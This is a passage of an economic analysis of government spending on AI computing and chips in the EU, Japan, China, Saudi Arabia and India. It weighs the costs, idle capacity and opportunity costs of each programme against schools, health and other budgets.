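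The Court's April 2025 audit of the EU's chip strategy was harsher. The EU wanted a fifth of the world chip market by 2030, which the auditors found very unlikely, citing a Commission forecast of 11.7%. They also noted that the Commission controlled only about 5% of the €86 billion expected under the strategy, while member states and companies decided on the rest. The EU budget is due to supply a sixth of the money for gigafactories, which gives Brussels more influence than it had over chips, but most of the plan still depends on decisions made by others.

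The Commission's main proposal of 2026 relies more on regulation than on spending. Christoph writes that the Cloud and AI Development Act, proposed on 3 June, aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. If private companies build most of this capacity, it will take little money from other EU programmes. The data centres will still compete with factories and housing for electricity and grid connections, an effect that will not appear in any EU budget.

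### Japan's ten trillion yen

In November 2024 the Japanese government promised more than ¥10 trillion of public support for chips and AI by fiscal 2030. About ¥6 trillion would be grants and research contracts, and at least ¥4 trillion would be financial support such as equity and loan guarantees. The total combines types of support with very different costs to the public.

| Form of support | If the company succeeds | If the company fails |
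|---|---|---|
| Grant or research contract | The state has spent the full sum | The state has spent the full sum |
| Loan | The state gets its money back with interest | The state loses what it cannot recover |
| Loan guarantee | The state pays nothing | The state repays the lender |
| Equity | The state owns shares it can sell | The shares may be worthless |

Suppose the state guarantees ¥1 trillion of bank loans with a 20% chance of default, and the banks would recover half of the money after a default. The expected cost is ¥100 billion, a tenth of the headline figure. The state would actually pay either nothing or ¥500 billion, and the ¥500 billion would come due years after the announcement, probably during a slump in the chip industry.

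Before fiscal 2026, most of the chip money came through supplementary budgets, which Japan passes during the financial year and funds largely with new bonds. So the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, the successor to the ministry behind the Fifth Generation project, did not have to take the money from schools or hospitals. A law passed in 2025 authorised special bridging bonds for the new package. The government plans to repay them largely from a state investment account, whose income includes dividends on the government's shares in the telephone company NTT and in Japan Tobacco.

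If the government borrowed the whole ¥6 trillion at 3%, the interest would be ¥180 billion a year. That is more than three times what the ministry spent on the Fifth Generation project over eleven years, but only about 0.6% of the ¥31 trillion Japan budgeted for debt service in fiscal 2026, so the package alone will not strain the public finances. The displacement comes later, when dividends that could have paid for other state investments are used to repay the bonds.

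A new chip plant also needs process engineers and builders whom other firms want to hire. In a country with a shrinking workforce, the loss to those firms could be larger than the interest on the borrowed money.

In April 2024 the finance ministry compared Japan's chip support with that of other countries in figures for the Fiscal System Council, which advises the finance minister. Japan had set aside ¥3.9 trillion over three years, or 0.71% of GDP, against 0.41% in Germany, 0.21% in the United States and 0.20% in France. These figures somewhat overstate Japan's relative generosity, because the American one omits the 2022 CHIPS Act's tax credit for chip factories. It matches the Act's direct funding alone, about $53 billion.

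### Rapidus and the domestic models

The largest single commitment is to Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips, among the most advanced in the world, at a new plant in Hokkaido. Japanese firms were several generations behind at the time. Eight large companies, including Toyota and Sony, invested a total of ¥7.3 billion. By spring 2025 the government had approved about ¥1.7 trillion in support, more than 200 times as much. In November 2025 the ministry set out plans to raise total support to about ¥2.9 trillion by fiscal 2027, including equity as well as research funding.

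Because its founders hold small stakes, Rapidus resembles the Fifth Generation project more than the chip project of the 1970s, for which the companies paid more than half the cost. Rapidus needs private shareholders and bank loans to reach mass production, and the government intends to guarantee some of the loans. Guaranteed loans are weaker evidence of confidence in the company than money that investors could lose.

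Rapidus produced working 2-nanometre transistors at its pilot line in July 2025. That reduced the technical uncertainty, but not the commercial uncertainty about whether it can make the chips reliably in large numbers and whether customers will leave established suppliers for it. The ministry can stop funding the company when it reviews its plan and budget each year, but as with Concorde, each year's spending makes stopping politically harder.

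Support for Japanese AI models is smaller. Since 2024 a ministry programme called GENIAC has helped companies pay for the computing time to train models. The fiscal 2026 budget set aside about ¥387 billion for domestic models, data and AI for robots, out of a total of ¥1.23 trillion for chips and AI. The ministry put this money in the regular budget, where it competes openly with other requests, so displacement of other spending should become easier to see.

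### What does the money let a government demand?

Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, proposed a test for such spending in August 2026. He thinks ministers use the word "sovereignty" to justify almost any purchase, and would have finance ministries ask three questions before approving one: which national objective it serves, and by what steps; how much bargaining power it creates and whether the country can use that power; and what the same money would produce in its next-best use.

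Christoph defines bargaining power as what a government can credibly demand because the other side would lose more by walking away. He takes the idea from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who showed that such power comes from positions in economic networks that others cannot leave without unacceptable losses, such as Taiwan's place in advanced chipmaking. A capability that many countries have may be useful, but it gives none of them this kind of power.

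Christoph would have the government build the capability at home if the bargaining power is worth more than the next-best use of the money. Otherwise, it should share the cost with neighbouring countries or buy from the market on terms that let it switch suppliers.

His Japanese example is JSR, which makes photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used to print circuits on silicon. Every advanced chip factory needs them, and few companies make them. In 2024 Japan Investment Corporation, a state-backed fund that the trade ministry oversees, bought JSR for $6 billion. But Japan could already control the supply through its export laws. In 2019 it had restricted exports of photoresists and two other chemicals to South Korea, at no cost to its budget. South Korea responded by finding suppliers in Belgium, the United States and Taiwan, which shows that restricting exports can weaken a country's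 control over supply.

Christoph concludes that the purchase of JSR added little to what the export laws already gave Japan. In May 2026 Reuters reported that the fund was considering selling the company and that two Japanese companies were interested. Christoph takes this as a sign that the state was treating JSR as an investment.

He is probably right about the bargaining power, but the cost of owning JSR depends on its resale price as well as the $6 billion purchase price. If the fund sold JSR after two years for about $6.4 billion, it would have earned 3% a year, and taxpayers would have lost little or nothing at a 3% discount rate. At 7%, the sale would have to bring in almost $6.9 billion to avoid a loss. The fund also said it wanted to consolidate the industry, and a test of bargaining power does not measure whether it did.

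Switzerland's Apertus model has been openly available since September 2025, as its makers had always intended, so the Swiss government cannot withhold it from anyone. Christoph writes that Switzerland could have bought commercial access to stronger models for a similar amount. Instead, it got more independence from closed suppliers and a model that others can build on. He would put the cost in the research budget, or count it as an attempt to influence technical standards.

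That seems fair, and the amount at stake was small. At a commercial price of $2 an hour, which is invented but plausible, the 10 million processor-hours would have cost $20 million, whereas Japan paid 300 times as much for JSR.

Christoph's rule is harder to apply than his examples suggest, because it compares bargaining power with the return on a hospital or a research grant, and these have no obvious common unit. Sometimes an analyst can value both in euros. For example, the Commission's 2025 proposal would let EuroHPC negotiate contracts for AI chips on behalf of all the gigafactories. Seven sites of the minimum size would need the equivalent of 525,000 H100s. If joint buying took 5% off a €15 billion order, the bargaining power would be worth €750 million. But a supplier with more orders than it can fill has little reason to give such a discount, and most of these chips will come from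 American companies that Europe cannot easily replace.

Rapidus would do badly on the test at first, because its customers could go back to Taiwan's TSMC or to Samsung. The better argument for Rapidus is that it would insure Japan against losing those suppliers. Britain's ministers can make the same argument for their supercomputers. Christoph's second question doesn't cover that benefit, so a ministry would have to count it under the first question.

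Christoph himself raises the most serious objection, that a strict test would have rejected some investments that later succeeded. His own example of bargaining power may be one of them. Taiwan's government put up almost half of TSMC's starting capital in 1987, when nobody else depended on the company and it did not yet give Taiwan any leverage over other countries. But many governments have backed chipmakers that never became indispensable, and a finance ministry cannot learn from TSMC's success how to recognise the next one. A modern chip plant cannot be one of the small bets that Christoph prefers, but the Japanese government could still set a date for renewing or ending its support for Rapidus.

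## China's state-funded computing centres

In China, hundreds of cities and counties pay for AI computing alongside the central government, often through companies they own. The EU and Japan each announced a total for their AI spending, but researchers have to piece together China's from tenders, company accounts and satellite images.

### How the money reaches the machines

The national plan, Eastern Data, Western Computing, started in 2022 and steers data centres towards eight hubs. Several are in western provinces, where land and electricity are cheap, and are meant to serve the crowded cities of the east. A hub gets investment and better access to digital infrastructure but must meet strict targets for utilisation and clean power, according to China Money Network's *China’s Shift to Western AI Data Centers Signals Tech Boom* (2026). TechRadar's *China is quietly building a data center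 empire in its poorest provinces* puts the requirement for renewable electricity at 80%.

Beijing's main goal was a capacity target. A 2023 action plan called for 300 exaflops (300 quintillion calculations per second) of computing power by 2025, 35% of it for AI (Liu, 2024, *智能算力年增速达65% 中国智算中心建设提速*). Local officials could help meet the target by building computing centres. Dong'e, a county in Shandong, once planned one costing 1.5 billion yuan. *全国500座智算中心* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, argues that officials favoured such centres because they could count the racks and hold an opening ceremony. Their superiors judged them on investment and capacity, whereas a company cares about the cost of each hour a chip works.

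Most of these centres' costs fall on local government financing vehicles, companies that cities set up to borrow for public works. Cities also help operators and their customers directly. Zhang and Xu, writing in the national statistics bureau's newspaper, describe computing subsidies and electricity rebates in Jiujiang, in the south-east. The city's 2 billion yuan fund has already invested 1.085 billion, mainly in power and computing infrastructure. Sixth Tone reported that a new centre in Zhengzhou gave local technology firms free computing vouchers.

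The opportunity cost of cheap power depends on its source. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes data centres in western China as a way to absorb surplus wind and solar power. Using that power costs society almost nothing if the grid would otherwise have wasted it. In Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, data centres get more than 86% of their electricity from green sources. In Jiujiang, thermal plants generated 88% of large producers' electricity in 2025, so a rebate there encourages more fuel use.

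Only some of this support appears in published budgets. A city's accounts should include what it spends on subsidies, vouchers and its share of investment funds, though often within a broader line for industry or technology. If a city-owned company builds a centre with bank loans, the budget need not show anything unless the city later rescues the company. A discount on power may not appear either, because a generator or grid company can accept a lower price.

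### What governments spent

The best available count of direct public spending comes from Reuters, which reviewed government procurement documents. Its report, carried by Malay Mail (2025), found that state investment in computing centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion (about $3.4 billion) in 2024. The state had invested another 12.4 billion yuan by late July 2025, most of it in Xinjiang, in the far west.

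The 2024 figure is less than 0.1% of the roughly 28 trillion yuan that Chinese governments spent through their general budgets that year. It is too low because it excludes what city-owned companies and the state telecoms firms bought without a government tender. Private companies spend far more. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance together plan to invest at least 680 billion yuan in 2026, according to Huxiu's figures.

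Some local governments were already having doubts, and cancelled 11 data centre projects in 2023 and more than 100 in the 18 months to July 2025.

### How idle the centres were

Press reports and policy papers quote several figures for how much of the new capacity anyone used. They measure different things.

| Figure | What it covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% used | Ordinary processors in privately held servers, 2024 | State Information Centre, a government research body |
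| Up to 80% unused | Newly built computing capacity, early 2025 | Chinese news outlets |
| 20–30% used | Computing centres, mid-2025 | Four unnamed people who spoke to Reuters |
| 36.8% used | AI chip-hours during 2025 | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) |
| About 30% used | Average for AI centres, 2026 | A research institute of the server maker Inspur |

The Star's *Tech war* (2024) reported the lowest figure in an article about a glut of AI data centres, but that figure does not cover AI chips. MIT Technology Review brought the second to English readers in an investigation that AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) summarises. "Up to 80%" is a maximum, and it applies only to new centres, which need time to find customers.

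The most precise figure comes from CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, which counted 3.8 billion chip-hours available in 2025 and 1.4 billion used, according to Huxiu. But 434,000 chips running all year would provide 3.8 billion hours, and China bought more than 2.7 million AI accelerators in 2024 alone, so the count probably leaves out most of the large technology companies' machines.

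Inspur's average may also mislead if it counts all centres equally, regardless of size. If nine small centres with 1,000 chips each are 20% busy and one giant with 50,000 chips is 90% busy, the average centre is 27% busy, but 79% of the chips are working. An average of around 30% can therefore be correct even in a country that is short of computing power.

CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) provides the best evidence about the public centres. It reports that use varies widely and that the centres led by local governments and state-owned platforms have the most room to improve. CAICT belongs to the ministry that promoted their construction, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

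Many centres were also the wrong size. Training a large general model takes a cluster of around 10,000 chips, while a typical local centre has about 100 petaflops of computing power, equivalent to roughly 320 Nvidia A100 chips. Such a centre can adapt or run a model but cannot train a leading one, and in 2023 few customers were running models on a large scale. Many remote sites were also too far from users to respond quickly enough for real-time services.

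Some centres were busy, though they were exceptions. CAICT says that a centre in Ningbo has had more than 80% of its capacity in use since it opened in January 2023. One in Lichuan, a small city in Hubei, filled over 80% of its capacity within three months by offering models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, to local tourism, schools and hospitals. Although CAICT chose both as success stories, they show that a public centre could find customers.

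### Shortage and surplus in 2026

Chinese users' daily use of AI models reached about 140 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) by March 2026, up from about 100 billion in early 2024, according to a Xinhua report on CAICT's research. Xinhua's *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (2026) reports that AI computing capacity also grew, rising 146% in a year to 2,592 exaflops at the end of September.

This demand filled the good machines first. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported that the country's leading AI chip maker had put off selling abroad. Alibaba's chief executive said its cloud business had almost no idle chips. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, tracked over 24 gigawatts of data centres run by more than 60 operators, and they call the idea that "China is empty" a lazy assumption.

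Older and weaker machines did not benefit as much. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) attributes their low use to incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between suppliers and customers. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* reported that a manager at a local network company said at a Shanghai conference in November that surplus and shortage existed at the same time. Customers were in places that lacked power rather than in those where it was cheap.

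Idle chips are a loss when other firms cannot get enough of them. Huxiu estimates that China's main advanced foundry can make 2.6 million AI chips in 2026, against demand for at least 4.2 million. But the unused hours in CAICT's 2025 count equal only about 274,000 chips running all year, roughly a sixth of that shortfall, and many of the idle chips are too weak for what the companies want to do. The public centres probably made the shortage slightly worse, but they did not cause it.

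Sixth Tone compares the idle centres to the optical fibre that telecoms companies laid in the 1990s, which later proved useful. The comparison works for the buildings and grid connections but is much weaker for the chips, because a chip that stood idle in 2023 and 2024 had lost some of its most useful years before demand arrived.

The central government has tried to stop the waste. In 2025 the state planner banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects and began asking for proof of customers before approving others. It also wants to connect public centres into a national network by 2028 and sell their spare capacity. An early local version in Wuxi pooled 20 centres but had sold only 24 million yuan of computing to 17 companies by the time of CAICT's report. Chips from different makers also remain hard to combine.

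### The IMF's estimate of the wider cost

Computing centres are a small part of Chinese industrial policy. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper *Industrial Policy in China* (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025) estimates that support for favoured industries costs the equivalent of about 4% of GDP a year. The estimate includes cash subsidies, tax benefits, cheap credit and cheap land, and is based on listed companies' accounts and the land registry. The 2024 tenders for computing centres were worth about 0.5% of that sum.

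Much of the 4% is a transfer from taxpayers to companies, so it does not measure what the country lost. To estimate the loss, the economists used a model of how policy moves workers and capital between firms. If a subsidy leads a company to hire someone who adds 300,000 yuan a year to output there but would have added 400,000 elsewhere, the economy loses 100,000 yuan a year. They estimate that such shifts reduced productivity across all firms by about 1.2%.

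Economists have long objected that such models treat nearly every difference in returns between firms as misallocated resources, when some differences come from accounting errors or new factories that have not reached full production. Listed companies may also receive more support than unlisted ones, which would make the 4% estimate too high. The model compares how resources are used now, so it would miss any gain in security or a large rise in an industry's productivity ten years after a subsidy.

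The economists accept that policy helped particular industries to develop, but their NewsDay column, *The hidden costs of China's industrial policy*, emphasises the waste that arises when local governments compete to subsidise the same sectors. AI fits that description, since 119 of China's 293 prefecture-level cities named it in their latest five-year plans.

Studies of individual firms mostly support this concern. Lee Branstetter, Guangwei Li and Mengjia Ren examined listed Chinese companies from 2007 to 2018 and found that subsidies tended to go to less productive firms, whose productivity then grew more slowly. They found no productivity gain even from research subsidies, although subsidised firms employed more people. Officials may have been protecting jobs in weak companies. If so, the companies' weakness was at least as much a cause of the subsidies as a result of them.

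*Decoding China's Industrial Policies* (Fang, Li and Lu, 2025) used language models to read some 3 million government documents. Firms had lower revenue, profits and productivity in cities that copied other cities' policies, according to a Stanford summary, SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*. These cities may have had weaker firms to begin with, but the result is consistent with earlier work by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, who found that Chinese subsidies raised productivity when governments gave them to competitive industries or spread them among many firms.

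CAICT takes the opposite view of computing in particular. In a September 2025 report on the computing economy, it says that the industry's growth and policy support significantly increased GDP. GDP is a poor test here, because building a centre adds to GDP that year even if the centre then sits idle.

### What local governments gave up

Guizhou, a poor province in south-west China, is heavily in debt and has some of the country's largest data centres. China Money Network's *China's Data Center Expansion* (2026) reports that researchers doubt whether the centres create many local jobs or raise incomes much.

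AI did not cause the debt, which was already a problem before the boom in AI centres began. In December 2022, a road and bridge company owned by the city of Zunyi, in Guizhou, had to spread 15.6 billion yuan of bank loans over twenty years. Nationwide, local governments' yearly income from land sales fell from 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to 4.9 trillion in 2024, a drop more than 150 times as large as their 2024 spending on computing centres through tenders.

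Local governments in China can use special bonds to fund computing infrastructure, and since 2025 they have also been allowed to use part of them to pay companies they owe. Beijing limits the amount of these bonds each year, so bond money spent on a computing centre is not available to pay an overdue builder. Computing centres could displace other spending in this way, but the national totals do not show that they have.

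The link between AI spending and cuts to social spending is similarly unproven. A 1.5 billion yuan computing centre is a trivial expense nationally but an enormous one for a county, and the loan payments could eventually come out of money for schools or clinics. Proving this would require finding a county that cut or refused such spending to cover a centre's losses. Falling land sales would have forced many of these counties to make cuts even without a computing centre.

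### Whether the money bought independence

Supporters can answer that the centres were always meant to do more than make a profit. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so a domestic chip industry has option value even while its products are worse than foreign ones.

Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gives an idea of how far that industry has come. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to work out how much power the computers in each building could use. They based this on the size and number of cooling units, which determine how much heat a building can remove. They then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

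Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Horinger has about 113,000 Huawei chips in operation, with the combined computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s. The H100 figure has a wide range, from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. Even at the top of that range, Horinger would have only an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power. The paper puts Horinger's cost at $6.4 billion, almost twice the total value of the 2024 tenders.

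The gap extends beyond one site. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese centres likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, calculate that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less total computing power than Nvidia. The main limit is a shortage of fast memory chips, and building another half-empty data centre in western China would not relieve it.

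Horinger is Huawei's investment, not a public computing centre, so it shows what Chinese industry can do and only indirectly what the state paid for. Public centres in Chongqing and Hangzhou used domestic hardware, which gave Huawei and its Chinese rivals customers while many private firms still preferred Nvidia. The centres served as guaranteed buyers, much as NASA once did. Chinese chips' share of the domestic market rose from 15% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, but American export controls would have pushed customers towards them even without subsidies.

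Two results since then are more impressive than the market share. State-owned China Telecom trained a trillion-parameter model entirely on domestic chips. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's new Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek has a strong incentive to choose the cheapest chips that work, so its use of Huawei's is better evidence of their value than an official's order for a public centre.

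Relying on domestic chips is expensive for China when foreign ones are available. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. But Chinese buyers cannot count on being allowed to import them. For several years companies got around American export controls by renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. On 19 November 2026 a new American rule began to require licences for much of this renting too, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule makes domestic chips more valuable, including those in underused public centres, if their owners can get software to run on them.

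## Saudi Arabia and India: AI spending against other development plans

Saudi Arabia pays for most of its AI programme through the Public Investment Fund (PIF), a state fund that invests the country's oil wealth outside the government budget. India pays for its programme from a budget that parliament votes on every year, so anyone can check the government's announcements against yearly spending figures. The PIF, by contrast, reports its results for all its companies together.

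### Humain's promised money

The PIF launched Humain in May 2025 to build data centres, sell cloud computing and develop AI models, including an Arabic one called ALLaM. Aramco, the national oil company, completed its purchase of a 49% stake in Humain in November 2026, leaving the PIF with 51%, as Abdel Azim (2026) reports in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*.

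Humain had planned 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034, according to *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026). The Aramco announcement raised the 2030 figure to 3 gigawatts. The kingdom's data centres had a total capacity of 467 megawatts in early 2026, so Humain intends to build more than six times that within about four years.

EnterpriseAM reported that Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, put the cost of reaching 6.6 gigawatts by 2034 at about $77 billion. That is less than $12 billion per gigawatt, which looks too low to include all the chips. Humain's first 50-megawatt site was to hold 18,000 Nvidia chips, which at an assumed $40,000 each would alone cost more than $14 billion per gigawatt. Either customers will buy many of the chips themselves or the full cost is well above $77 billion.

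Much less money than that is in place. *HumAIn* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, puts the fund's allocation to AI ventures at more than $40 billion, but Humain is only one of those ventures. The National Infrastructure Fund, another Saudi state body, agreed in January 2026 to provide Humain with up to $1.2 billion, under what AFP's *Saudi's Humain secures $1.2 bn to expand AI, digital infrastructure* (2026) describes as a non-binding framework. In November the two signed deals for $667 million, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

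| Amount | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $77 billion | Humain's data centres up to 2034 | Chief executive's estimate |
| Over $40 billion | All the PIF's AI ventures | Allocated |
| $2.6 billion | Aramco's contribution to Humain | Cash due during 2026 |
| $2.5 billion | New data centres | Humain is looking for investors |
| Up to $1.2 billion | 250 megawatts of data centres | Non-binding agreement |
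| $667 million | AI infrastructure | Financing deals signed |

These amounts overlap, and none of them is a record of what Humain has spent.

Aramco's $2.6 billion (9.9 billion riyals) is the firmest commitment, but most of it is effectively public money. The Saudi state owns most of Aramco, so most of this sum would have gone to the government or the PIF if Aramco had paid it out as dividends. The commitment equals about 4% of the government's expected deficit for 2026.

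### What the fund gave up

The PIF managed more than $900 billion at the end of 2025 and made a profit of $17 billion that year, according to Arab News' *Public Investment Fund revenue rises 9% to $120bn* (2026). Arab News' *PIF assets rise 5% to $1.21tn, net profit more than doubles* (2026) puts total assets higher, at 4.54 trillion riyals ($1.21 trillion), using the accounts the fund filed in London. Those accounts probably include everything its subsidiaries own, including assets bought with borrowed money.

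The AI allocation is less than 5% of what the fund manages but more than twice its profit for 2025. Since 2017 the fund has earned an average of 5.8% a year. If it put the whole $40 billion into AI and could otherwise have earned that average, it would give up about $2.3 billion a year until the data centres made money. The true figure depends on what the fund would have invested in instead, which might have earned much less than the average.

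The PIF cannot easily pay for everything it has announced. Kurt Davis, who advises on debt at the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, told Hancock that the fund had been explicit that its companies "must reduce their draw on the sovereign". Humain is preparing to sell shares to the public by 2029, partly because state money is short and partly because outside investors, especially American ones, may help it get permission to buy advanced American chips.

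Neom, a group of new cities and resorts in the north-west, is the obvious place to look for projects displaced by AI spending. *Saudi Arabia redirects towards AI* (2026), from the regional construction trade magazine MEED, took the start of work at Oxagon, Neom's industrial city, as a sign that Saudi spending was moving to AI, and described the change as "not painless" for other projects. This is good evidence that priorities changed, but it does not establish how much money moved or which projects lost it.

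The timing also complicates the charge, because press reports in 2024, a year before Humain was founded, already described cutbacks at The Line, Neom's planned 170-kilometre city. High costs and weaker oil income would probably have forced cuts at Neom even without an AI programme. To prove budget displacement, a critic would need evidence that the fund's board decided to move a stated sum from Neom to Humain.

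Neom is also gaining from AI. In October 2026 the cloud company Nebius became the first customer for Humain's campus there (Arab News, *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*, 2026). If the campus uses roads and power lines that the state already built for Neom and has no better use for, its opportunity cost is lower than on an empty site.

The government itself is running a deficit. Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia approves 2027 budget, projects narrower deficit* (2026) puts the expected 2026 deficit at 245 billion riyals, or 4.9% of GDP. For 2027, the government plans to cut spending by about 3%, reduce the deficit to 191 billion riyals, and spend about 544 billion riyals on education, health, social development and municipal services. MEED's *Saudi budget trims spending as debt costs climb* (2026) reports that financing costs will rise by 31% and that cuts to utility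 subsidies will offset the increase.

The fund's investments in Humain are outside the budget, so AI did not cause this deficit. But a government with a deficit has less to transfer to the fund and may want more money back from it. Any effect on public services would come through those transfers and would be hard to separate from the effect of oil prices.

### Whether cheap power will bring customers

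Humain planned to use Saudi Arabia's cheap energy, empty land and state money to become one of the world's largest sellers of computing, according to *The 'Switzerland' of AI* (Martin, 2026). The World Bank economist Michael Lokshin doubts that cheap energy gives a country much advantage in this business. In *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026), he modelled trade in AI computing among 85 countries and found that production costs differ by only 12 to 20%, because hardware is the largest cost and sells at world prices. Customers' doubts about a country's data laws or regulation can easily outweigh such a small difference.

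His model is less discouraging for Saudi Arabia than for poorer countries, because one of the obstacles he lists is access to finance, which the kingdom has. Security is a bigger problem. Drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, and Houthi forces in Yemen were attacking targets in Saudi Arabia when the cabinet approved the 2027 budget. Customers that can rent the same chips in Finland will want a discount for that risk.

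### India's budget and what it spent

In March 2024 the Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme worth ₹103.72 billion (10,372 crore), or about $1.2 billion. It divided the money among seven activities, with about 44% going to computing capacity and 2% to datasets. The total was a ceiling and, according to veda.ng, a personal website that analyses parliamentary answers on the mission, not an annual payment.

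Indian budgets give three figures for each programme: the budget at the start of the financial year in April, a revised estimate published about two months before the year ends, and actual spending, published a year later. The amounts below are in crores of rupees.

| Financial year | Budget | Revised estimate | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 552 | 173 | 19 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000 | 800 | Due in the next budget |
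| 2026–27 | 1,000 | Due in the next budget | Due in 2028 |

In its first year, while the government was still choosing companies to supply the computing, the mission spent less than 4% of that year's budget. Grover (2025), in the Financial Express, gave the year's actual spending as ₹173 crore, but this was the revised estimate, and the final figure was a ninth of it. Even if the mission spends all of the ₹800 crore and ₹1,000 crore for the next two years, it will have used less than 18% of its approved total after three of its five years.

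Some headlines about India's AI budget contradict each other because they use different baselines. TelecomLive's *AI plan collides with funding reality as budget halves outlay* compares the 2026–27 budget with the previous year's budget and finds a 50% cut. PRS Legislative Research, an Indian think tank, compares it with the previous year's revised estimate and finds a 25% rise. A year earlier, CeRAI's *Announcements on AI in the 2025-26 Union Budget* compared a full budget with a revised estimate that was already low and found a 1,056% increase. Each calculation is correct, but only actual spending shows how much public money the programme used.

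The mission relies on private companies to offer most of its processors at agreed prices, rather than buying them itself. The government pays up to 40% of the bill for start-ups, researchers and public bodies. By the end of 2025 the government counted more than 38,000 processors in the scheme, at an average price to users of about ₹65 an hour.

The budget gives a rough idea of how much these processors were used, which the count does not show. If ₹65 is 60% of the full price, the subsidy is about ₹43 an hour, and keeping 38,000 processors busy all year would cost the government around ₹1,440 crore. The revised estimate for the entire mission in 2025–26 was ₹800 crore. Some processors were added during the year, and payments can lag behind use, but subsidised users probably still filled only part of the capacity. Unlike Chinese cities, India avoids paying for idle machines because the companies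 that own them bear the loss.

In late 2025, Google pledged to invest $15 billion in India over several years and Microsoft pledged $17.5 billion, together more than 25 times the mission's approved total. These planned private investments displace public spending only to the extent that governments help pay for them.

### Schools, clinics and laboratories

In 2026–27 India's central government budgeted ₹139,289 crore for education and ₹106,530 crore for health, according to PRS Legislative Research. The AI mission's ₹1,000 crore, or about ₹7 per person, equals 0.7% of the education budget and 0.9% of the health budget. State governments pay for most schools and hospitals, so the mission is even smaller relative to total public spending on education and health.

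Other changes in the same budget are much larger. The national programme for piped drinking water rose from a revised ₹17,000 crore in 2025–26 to ₹67,670 crore in 2026–27, an increase about fifty times the AI mission's whole budget. Changes of this size make it impossible to tell from budget totals whether the mission took money from health or education.

A small share does not prove that the money is well spent. But a critic who would rather have spent the ₹1,000 crore on clinics still has to show that the government could have found doctors for them.

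PRS reports that India left part of its budget for research and innovation in higher education unspent between 2017–18 and 2024–25. In central universities, 56% of professors' posts were vacant. Moving the AI mission's budget to universities might therefore have left more money unspent, at least until they hired people to use it.

The programmes that compete most directly with the AI mission for money are in the same ministry. The ministry's budget for research on electronics and information technology stayed at about ₹1,250 crore, while the AI mission's rose by ₹200 crore from the revised estimate. But support for chip manufacturing rose by ₹3,700 crore, so it is more likely than the AI mission to be the cause of any squeeze. The ministry has also spent well under its full budget in recent years, using between 57% (in 2022–23) and an estimated 78% (in 2025–26).

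Unspent money can still displace other uses. The government allocated the mission ₹2,000 crore and took back ₹1,200 crore towards the end of the year. Until then, no other programme could have planned to use that ₹1,200 crore, which might otherwise have gone to another ministry at the start of the year or reduced borrowing.

### The case for adoption

In November 2026, David Grigorian of the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, argued that most developing countries should not try to buy their way into AI. He writes in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (Grigorian, 2026) that high public debt leaves governments little room for expensive AI industrial policies, whose full budget costs are often poorly measured. He recommends that governments improve governance and create conditions in which businesses can use AI productively.

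Debt raises the cost of a data centre as well as making it harder to afford. Suppose two governments each borrow $100 million for computers that last five years, one at 3% interest and the other at 10%. The first repays about $21.8 million a year and the second $26.4 million, which is 21% more for the same machines. That difference is larger than the range of production costs in Lokshin's model, so cheap electricity would not make up for it.

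*Two speed AI*, a DT Next opinion article about industrial policy, similarly argues that using AI for a specific purpose costs a fraction of what building a new model costs. Bove (2026), in *Before AI gains materialize*, also reports that the credit rating agency Moody's warns governments will have to deal with the spending and debt before AI raises productivity.

The argument applies more directly to India than to Saudi Arabia, which still pays less than 3% interest on more than half of its debt. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) notes that all eleven mentions of AI in that year's budget speech were about uses such as farming, education and public services. Officials described the smaller budget as deliberate, although first-year spending suggests the mission would have struggled to spend much more.

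### The risk of staying dependent

The strongest reply to Grigorian is that a country that only adopts AI will depend on foreign companies for the price, availability and even language of what it uses. CSIS's *An Open Door* reports a fear among developing countries that they will fall into a new form of digital colonialism unless they can adapt existing models or build new ones.

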